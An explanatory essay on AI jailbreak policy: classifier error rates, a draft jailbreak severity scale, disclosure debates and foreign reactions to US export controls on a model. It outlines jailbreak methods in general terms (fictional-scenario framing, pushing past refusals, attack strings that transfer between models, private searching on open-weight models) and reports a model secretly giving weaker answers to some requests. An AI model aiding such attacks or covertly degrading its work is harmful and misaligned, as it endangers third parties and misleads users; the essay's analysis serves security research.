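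Developers cannot tell from either argument how long an attacker will need to find such a request, and the time varies widely. CNAS cites an Anthropic test, reported by January 2026, in which red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In April the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Much of the developers' plan deals with what happens after a classifier fails. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 already listed a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses), threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks, alongside classifiers and monitoring. Its competitors work in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, described its members' measures and their known limitations in its *FMF Technical Report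 on Mitigations* (2025).

Monitoring and bans matter because they limit retries. The hypothetical attacker in the case for restriction had a 1% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts, which gave about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans an account after five failed attempts, that account's chance of success is only 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). The attacker can open more accounts, but would need 20 in total to make 100 attempts.

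Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who keeps rewording a trick that the classifier already recognizes may never succeed. The assumed 1% is realistic in size, though. Gray Swan, a company that tests models with attacks drawn from public competitions, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the chance that a single attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 7% of the time against Astra and 25% against Neon.

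### The safety margin and its price

To ban people for failed jailbreak attempts, a provider has to distinguish those attempts from ordinary work, and classifiers do this badly when attackers are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.1% of flagged requests would be malicious.

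Even a classifier that caught every malicious request would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real one, because there are so many harmless requests. A provider that banned everyone who set off an alarm would lose about a thousand customers for each attacker. It therefore makes sense that a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model and the user keeps their account.

Adding a second check helps more. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe of the model's internal activity, which uses little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. If both stages had the error rates in the illustration and erred independently, about 9% of the final alarms would be real. In practice the two stages will share some mistakes, because an unusual request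 that triggers one often triggers the other. Anthropic reports that the system refuses far fewer requests than its predecessor and adds only about 1% to the compute required.

The safety margin consists of false alarms that the developer has chosen to accept. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It reasons that classifiers make mistakes near the boundary, so the boundary should be set well within the range of harmless requests. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets past the classifier may reach only a behaviour that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. The company calls this a minor jailbreak, and on June 30 it classed every jailbreak of Fable reported up to then as minor, including Amazon's.

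The margin mostly burdens people who work in the subjects it covers. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable are meant to block all penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and all exploit writing until the company has better ways to limit such help to people it trusts. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools already find. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, puts the model's overall rate of switching to the weaker model at under 5%. The rate would be much higher for security professionals. Their work also sets off repeated alarms, so a rule based on repeated alarms will flag penetration testers as well as criminals.

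Resilient Cyber reports that many security practitioners and researchers are frustrated with the classifiers. When its author asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks while preparing the essay, the request set off the classifier, and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's findings, argues that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support her argument.

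Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company believes that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. The disguise is plausible because real research often looks dangerous. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, first had to isolate the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

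Over the summer Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable for their work. The company has also set up a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards.

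Anthropic defends the broad block on the grounds that the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a fair defence of the launch. But the size of the later cut in blocking suggests that most of the blocked questions were never hard to tell from dangerous ones, and that the classifier was unfinished. The questions still blocked are the ambiguous ones, and knowing who is asking will help more with those than a better classifier will.

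Outsiders have begun to measure both kinds of error together. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on December 1, rates models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. One part of the index tests whether the refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

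### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Security teams can look up a software flaw's severity rating in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In June, jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent that developers could use to decide which to fix first, or that governments could use to decide when to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organizations use Mythos for defence. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, when Fable returned.

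The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or other public models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
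| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does an attack take once the attacker knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | A technique that is already public |

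Assessors score capability gain first, because a jailbreak that scores zero there is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, they add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that has no quick fix and one that becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

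The scale separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting. A jailbreak that gives experienced hackers real help but takes an expert in language models many hours to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was supposed to provide in order to pick them out.

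Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples of the highest and lowest severity ratings. The highest, CJS-4, applies to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A jailbreak that produces a standard demonstration of SQL injection, an old database attack taught in many tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

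Three further examples use Log4Shell, an old software flaw that every scanner now detects. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, so capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes. In the third, the model finds it today, so capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0. A CJS level is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned.

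### Scoring the June finding

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable shows how much a severity rating depends on capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do the same work, and if its tests cover everything the technique can do, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The number of targets it worked on and how easily a criminal could have copied it would not change that rating.

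If the same prompts would also have led Fable to flaws that no other public model could find, as officials seem to have feared, the assessor would have to score the other axes, and some of those scores might be high. The technique had already worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above zero. Anthropic first described the prompts as simple, so an attacker would need hardly any skill at prompting. Discoverability is harder to judge. The researchers found the technique within days of the launch but did not publish it, and under the draft, a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability.

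The scale would have narrowed the argument in June, but it would not have ended it, because the two sides disagreed about the fact that determines the rating. Officials and Anthropic could have tested the technique on difficult flaws instead of arguing over whether the word "jailbreak" applied and whether the prompts were defensive in spirit. Such testing takes some time, but probably less than the eighteen days the controls lasted.

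### Who assigns the score

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to rate them low. Resilient Cyber expects a scale owned and maintained by AI companies to raise the same doubts about credibility as one that software vendors run for flaws in their own products. Anthropic has already had to defend such a judgment, when it dismissed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable in the week of its launch, as SecurityWeek reported.

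The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but only after the assessor has scored the axes. A company that wanted a low rating could get one without breaking the rule by choosing easy test cases, finding that other models also solve them, and scoring capability gain as zero.

CNAS proposes giving this task to the government. CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing body) and the National Security Agency would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one and its variants, test it on other companies' models and rate it. The rating would determine the response, which could range from a simple repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Three of CNAS's four axes (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's draft CJS scale. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart there. It measures whether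 a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a long conversation, or for an agent that carries out a long task by itself. Leaving it out seems a real omission, because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further by having US agencies sort the models themselves into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

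A government assessor has no shares to sell, but it would not necessarily be more open. In June, the Commerce Department acted without publishing a test or a threshold. Outsiders can check any rating only if they know which models the assessor compared and on which tasks. Unlike the department, Anthropic named the models it compared with Fable. But its promises to share information with the government do not let the public check a rating, and publishing the full technique so that everyone could repeat the test would raise the jailbreak's discoverability score.

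Security teams have a different complaint, based on their experience with the older CVSS system. Its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score worked no better than choosing at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its axes covers whether criminals are already using a jailbreak or what the jailbroken model can access. A jailbreak of a shop's customer-service chatbot would get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent that controls the company's servers.

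Anthropic can answer that it is rating the technique, and that each business has to work out its own exposure. Resilient Cyber expects that most businesses won't, as happened with CVSS. Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying countermeasures in such a case as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic could easily add active use to the scale as well.

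### A baseline that moves

Models improve every few months, so if a jailbreak is measured against "what other models can do", a behaviour that would have been critical in January may score zero by December, although it does as much damage as before. Two companies whose models could both write the same dangerous exploit could each point to the other's model and give their own jailbreak a zero.

The companies with the weakest safeguards may set the baseline for rating the severity of every company's jailbreaks. In July FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources" but leaves unclear whether that includes a rival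 model that anyone can jailbreak cheaply. If it does, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

The best reply is that the scale is meant to measure what a repair would achieve. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, shutting down one model in an emergency takes it away from legitimate users and barely slows the attackers. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to finding vulnerabilities. Once many public models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable find it too, because defenders gain more than attackers do.

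This helps a single company decide what to fix, but it is less useful to a government, which has to care about the total danger from all models and not only what each one adds. An article on Mythos in Just Security argues that safeguards can succeed only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open-source models. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all developers, made up of defences that some of them already use. A government could also keep two ratings, one for the gain over other tools and one for the harm the unblocked behaviour can do, whether or not other tools offer it too. The November proposal's hazard levels for models would be something like the second rating.

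### One repair at a time

The 99% block rate for the classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report is the company's own figure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes it to the company. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic's account mentions only a general judgment by CAISI that the safeguards were strong.

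Even if the figure is exact, it covers only one technique. It does not measure how well the classifier blocks variants or new, unrelated jailbreaks. Developers who respond to each report with a new classifier are always reacting to jailbreaks that someone has already found, and if each classifier also blocks a little more ordinary work, the model slowly becomes less useful.

Developers reply that software security has worked like this for decades. Programmers never run out of flaws to fix, but each repair forces attackers to look for another, and many give up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although they don't think current safeguards are robust. The biology classifier also shows that a company can later recover some of the lost usefulness.

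The comparison with software is weaker than it seems, because jailbreaks are harder to fix and developers must learn of a jailbreak before they can fix it. Criminals and intelligence services have no reason to report the jailbreaks they find, so the developer must either notice them in its traffic or wait for a friendly researcher to find them too. CNAS suggests that assessors test variants of every reported jailbreak, which would at least show whether a fix had stopped more than the reported examples.

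### Who has adopted the scale

The CJS scale is still a draft, and it has competitors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for weaknesses in AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. It gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a technique affects, and divides the rest equally between its flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output. A technique that worked on every model and every subject would therefore score at least 7, regardless of how dangerous its output was. The rating also doesn't account for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

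OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used standards for software security, is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. The Resilient Cyber essay calls OWASP the most natural organization to host a jailbreak scale, though its author is also a founding member of AIVSS. The essay warns that if every company and regulator invents its own scale, practitioners will have to translate between them, as they did with software flaws before CVSS.

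The industry has since moved towards a common system. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The Forum's support also matters because OpenAI is a member, whereas Anthropic's June announcement had named only Amazon, Microsoft and Google as drafting partners.

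No government has publicly adopted either version as its test for restricting a model. The US government might be using something similar in its voluntary framework, but it has kept the framework's contents secret. A company that rates a jailbreak CJS-1 today therefore cannot be sure that Commerce will not treat it as an emergency.

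## The case for publishing jailbreaks

Outsiders can't repeat the test behind a severity rating unless they know the technique. Advocates of publication therefore want researchers to be free to publish the jailbreaks they find, immediately or after the developer has had time to respond.

### Why publish

Supporters of publishing jailbreaks argue that many people are already looking for them. In the three days between Fable 5's launch and the export controls, Amazon's researchers found a bypass, a well-known hacker claimed another, and 0DIN, a programme that pays for weaknesses in AI models, found eleven. Hall (2026) explains in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model, so finding the eleven required no new research. A criminal who had followed the field might have had some of them on the same day. Supporters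 therefore think secrecy mostly keeps jailbreaks from people who obey the rules.

0DIN sells a scanner for such tests, and Hall does not say what the eleven jailbreaks unblocked. The figures also do not quite support the advocates' case, because they show that many bypasses exist but not that different people keep finding the same one. If attackers are unlikely to find a particular jailbreak on their own, publishing it helps them.

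Secrecy has drawbacks for people who aren't attackers. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a hosted model has to decide how far to trust the model's refusals and which checks to add, but it can't test for a technique it has never heard of. Similarly, when a company and a government disagree about how much a jailbreak matters, as they did in June, the public can't easily judge the dispute if the jailbreak is secret.

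Advocates also say that companies fix problems that become public. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on some AI research requests that, unlike its other safeguards, gave users no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the model's system card and estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do a task or tell the user that it won't. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course two days after the launch. Public pressure worked quickly in this case, but the problem was easy to fix because a company can reverse a policy simply by deciding to.

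0DIN's catalogue lists 130 known jailbreak techniques that worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5. Hall expects the last number to rise, because the suspension of Fable cut the test short. A drop that large still suggests that developers use what researchers already know. But it doesn't show that publication was necessary. Anthropic may have learned of the techniques from private reports or its own testing, and Fable's wide safety margin would have stopped some of them anyway.

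The remaining complaint is that strict safeguards keep legitimate researchers from useful work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The safeguards blocked the request and directed Helton to a form for Anthropic's verification programme. A published jailbreak might have been a quicker way around the block, but criminals can use it too, so this complaint is a better argument for more accurate classifiers and easier verification than for publication.

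### The older dispute over software flaws

Security researchers and software companies had much the same argument about flaws in ordinary software. In the 1990s many researchers published full details of flaws, often on public mailing lists, because companies ignored private reports. The companies answered that publication helped criminals exploit the flaws before customers could protect themselves. Coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately but publishes it after a deadline even if the company has done nothing, which gives the company a reason to act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

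Anthropic accepts this reasoning for software. In explaining Fable's safeguards, it says the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure "a net positive", because published reports help people who repair software more than people who attack it. It does not extend this claim to jailbreaks, and its draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a higher discoverability score if it is already public.

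There are good reasons to treat jailbreaks differently from software bugs. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code exactly, but many jailbreaks exploit an ability that people want the model to have, such as taking on roles, which it needs to write fiction. Moussouris made the same point about the ability to find and fix bugs in the passage that Willison quotes. Anthropic's draft allows for jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix because they exploit "a fundamental capability". If a developer can't repair a weakness in 90 days, the deadline only determines when attackers learn about it. The difference is one of degree, though, since Anthropic did block Amazon's technique, which led to more false alarms.

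The people at risk also differ. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web server, the server's owner can install the patch, switch off the affected feature or at least watch for attacks. The likely victims of a jailbroken chatbot are third parties, such as a company whose network someone attacks with the model's help, and knowing about the jailbreak does little to protect them. But hosted models suit disclosure better than ordinary software in one respect. Attackers often exploit a software flaw after the patch is out because many customers are slow to install it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can update the model for everyone at once.

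### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known publisher of jailbreaks is a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Within 48 hours of Fable 5's launch, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" the model with prompting methods that involved several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots as evidence. Pliny also released what they said was Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that the text is genuine. Even a genuine leak would matter little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count leaking one as a cybersecurity risk.

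Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained general information available in public sources. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is a long-known weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model. Anthropic said a review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to genuinely dangerous content. The company counts something as a true jailbreak only if it defeats those core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

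Others used the word "jailbreak" more broadly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reported the bypass as fact. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a draft severity scale with a wider definition, which covers any unusual way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, even if it unblocks only minor behaviours. The accompanying text lists safety training among the company's layers of protection. By that definition, Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable, if some of the screenshots are genuine. If Anthropic is right that the answers gave no uplift, the jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain, which makes it CJS-0.

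Publication settled less of the dispute than it could have, because screenshots are weak evidence of which model wrote an answer. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which may be why some of the outputs were not Fable's. Outsiders also can't see the usage records Anthropic reviewed. A neutral tester with Pliny's prompts and access to the model could have resolved most of the disagreement.

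Hall attributes the export controls to Pliny's post. That fits badly with the accounts that trace the controls to Amazon's unpublished findings, which reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. Fable was therefore withdrawn after a confidential report, so keeping a jailbreak private does not guarantee that a model will avoid a ban.

On July 24, 2026, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but said they would withhold it for fear of more model bans. It remains unclear whether the technique works or whether any developer has seen it. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from attackers but also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. Pliny's decision also points to a drawback of government restrictions, since people who value a model have a reason to keep quiet about its weaknesses if a jailbreak can get it withdrawn.

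### Ways to report a jailbreak

Researchers who would rather not publish a jailbreak can report it to the developer. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme to take reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting schemes. The programme does not cover jailbreaks that produce advice on drugs or explosives.

Developers also invite attacks on safeguards they are still testing. In one earlier Anthropic programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody got answers to more than five, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Such a programme shows how much effort failed, which published jailbreaks alone cannot show. But the company chooses the questions and decides what to report. 0DIN is independent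 of the developers and pays for jailbreaks according to their severity and impact, though its business also depends on jailbreaks seeming important.

When a jailbreak works on many companies' models, someone has to tell all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software flaws and publishes a notice afterwards. It followed the same procedure for two jailbreaks, described in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One of them, which David Kuszmar found and named Inception, relies on a fictional scenario. It worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other services. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025 and published a general description 50 days later. X, which makes the chatbot Grok, had only 17 days' notice before publication.

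CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but of the seven companies it listed, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had sent a statement for publication. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its protections but said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not "an architectural-level vulnerability". A company that takes this view may not feel bound by the deadlines it would accept for a software flaw.

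Researchers also need some protection from the companies they report jailbreaks to. To find a jailbreak, they have to violate usage policies, and a good monitoring system will flag them for it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension probably matters more in practice, because a provider can close an account in seconds. But criminals can also claim to be doing research. Developers could ask researchers to register first, but that would exclude people who want to stay anonymous, as Pliny does.

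### The complaint of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure also depends on companies responding to reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December 5 article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's complaint about Anthropic. In July the researcher, working with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon, had described seven ways of jailbreaking language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's share sale, the researcher tried one of them again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic did not respond to reports about this.

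The jailbreak was Inception, so the researcher is very probably Kuszmar. If so, the history began earlier than the dates in the complaint suggest, because CERT/CC notified Anthropic of Inception in March 2025.

This is one person's account, and "resolved" may have been accurate for the models Anthropic was running when it closed the report. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may not resist a prompt that its predecessor resisted. But a company can keep every reported prompt and test it on each new model, which is far easier than anticipating prompts nobody has written. If the same wording still worked, Anthropic either didn't run that test or didn't think the result was worth acting on.

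The second explanation is possible, since CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own. The researcher's examples of the seven techniques' output include recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, which are not hard to find elsewhere. They also include advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons, which sounds much worse, though few people could act on it. Even so, a company that has decided not to fix a problem can tell the person who reported it.

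### The case against publication

Once a jailbreak is posted publicly, people in any country can use it immediately, even if it took a skilled team weeks to develop. A developer that fixes the flaw protects only its own models. When the threat-intelligence firm Kela tested Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it found that jailbreaks already known to work on DeepSeek also worked on Qwen, as did an old one in which the model plays a grandmother. SecurityWeek noted that OpenAI had by then patched many such methods in ChatGPT. Publication may have helped improve ChatGPT's safeguards, but it also left people with techniques that still worked on models whose developers had done less to protect them.

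Jailbreaks can also work on models they weren't developed on. In July 2023, researchers published a way to break the guardrails of open-source systems by adding a long string of characters to a prompt. The New York Times (2023) reported that they were surprised to find it also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. This still happens. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on the most advanced systems.

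The transfer of jailbreaks between models weakens one of the developers' main defences. Monitoring and bans make it hard to keep retrying on a hosted model, but an attacker can run an open-weight model privately, fail as often as necessary, and take only the successful prompts to the hosted one. A published search method is therefore more dangerous than a published prompt, because a company can block the prompt but attackers can keep using the method to find others. The method is also more useful to defenders, who can use it to generate thousands of examples for training their classifiers. If attackers can search privately, keeping any single jailbreak secret offers less protection than it seems to.

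Opponents can reply that most criminals are not researchers and will use whatever is easiest to get. Some pay for jailbreaks, which suggests that the free ones don't meet all their needs, and a reliable public technique would save them the money.

CERT/CC's notice is a reasonable compromise. It named the affected services, described the type of weakness, gave the date each company learned of it, and left out the working prompts. That is enough for the public to see which companies respond, though if a technique is very simple, an attacker may be able to reproduce it from even a general description.

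### What evidence would settle it

Publishing a jailbreak lets more attackers use it but may shorten the time for which it works. Suppose ten criminal groups know a secret jailbreak and use it for 300 days before the developer notices, for a total of 3,000 group-days of misuse. If publication gives it to 1,000 groups and the developer fixes it in two days, the total falls to 2,000. If the fix takes a week, the total rises to 7,000. If only one group had known the secret, publication would have increased misuse even with the two-day fix, from 300 group-days to 2,000.

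These numbers are invented, but people could measure the real ones. People who run bounty programmes know how often two researchers independently submit the same jailbreak, which indicates how likely attackers are to find it unaided. Developers know how long they took to fix jailbreaks that were reported privately and those that appeared in public. If they have kept their traffic, they could also check whether anyone was using a technique before publication and how many accounts took it up afterwards. Outside testers could try each published jailbreak every few months on other companies' models and on the developer's newer ones. This would have caught Inception if the December complaint is accurate.

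Simply comparing repair times for publicly and privately reported jailbreaks would be misleading, because developers presumably fix the most dangerous ones quickly however they learn of them, and researchers may be more likely to publish the ones that companies ignored. Comparing jailbreaks of similar severity would remove part of that bias. Developers and bounty programmes hold most of the data, and they could release counts and repair times without revealing any prompts.

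## The case for independence from American control, and open-weight models

The order of June 12, 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from users everywhere, including in countries allied with the United States, whose governments had no say in it. Politicians and advisers in several of those countries concluded that their countries need models no foreign government can switch off. The quickest way to get one is to download an open-weight model. But a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards, so some people argue that safeguards on hosted models are pointless.

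### Reactions abroad

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and added, "It is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". According to The Decoder, he called the episode "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty". At the start of June, the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had already presented a plan to cut dependence on foreign technology, saying that Europe wanted "to make its own choices, avoiding risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers".

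Some reactions were angrier. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), wrote that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. It also complained that talk of existential risk served to justify closing off access to the most advanced models, at the expense of open-source AI.

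The EU then had to ask the White House, rather than Anthropic, for access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the order had also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In China, the worry predates the order. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a commentary in China-US Focus argued that China urgently needed "independent and controllable technological capabilities".

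Some Americans thought the order would hurt American exports. In 2025 President Trump set up a programme to sell complete packages of American AI to allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that cutting off every foreign user so "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to the people making decisions. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* also quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who thought the order could be a one-off.

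White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was weighing innovation against "national security concerns that affect both the United States and our allies". This argument is reasonable because European hospitals and power companies run much the same software as American ones, so a spy agency with an unguarded Fable could attack either. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, went further and said that "Europe is better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient.

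The way Commerce relaxed the order fits this argument poorly, though. The June 26 exemption restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, while allied governments kept waiting. If the aim was to protect allies too, the exemption should have covered their cyberdefenders. AI Frontiers makes the related point against Salla that defenders need the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

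The controls did little practical damage. They lasted eighteen days, and AI Frontiers judged that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do most of the work Europeans wanted from Fable. The precedent they set matters more. The research firm Gartner warned that governments would probably block access to models again, and the law firm HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for suddenly losing a model they depend on.

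### What independence would take

Few countries can afford to build their own frontier model. AI Frontiers points out that Meta was due to spend $125 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. It recommends that Europe instead make itself harder to cut off, by hosting data centres that American companies need and by acting together with Japan, South Korea and other countries that supply parts of the chip industry. That would take years and give Europe bargaining power rather than control.

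Open-weight models are available now. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, especially when people can download them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the advantages: the owner of a copy can run it privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it, and rely on it staying the same, because nobody else can alter or withdraw it.

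A downloaded copy gives only partial independence, because the owner keeps today's model for good but depends on the developer for the next one, and Chinese companies make the strongest open models. A ministry that gives such a model access to its email also risks outsiders hijacking it with hidden instructions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US testing body CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the Beijing company's model, and none worked. Attacks that CAISI developed specially for each model succeeded more often against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

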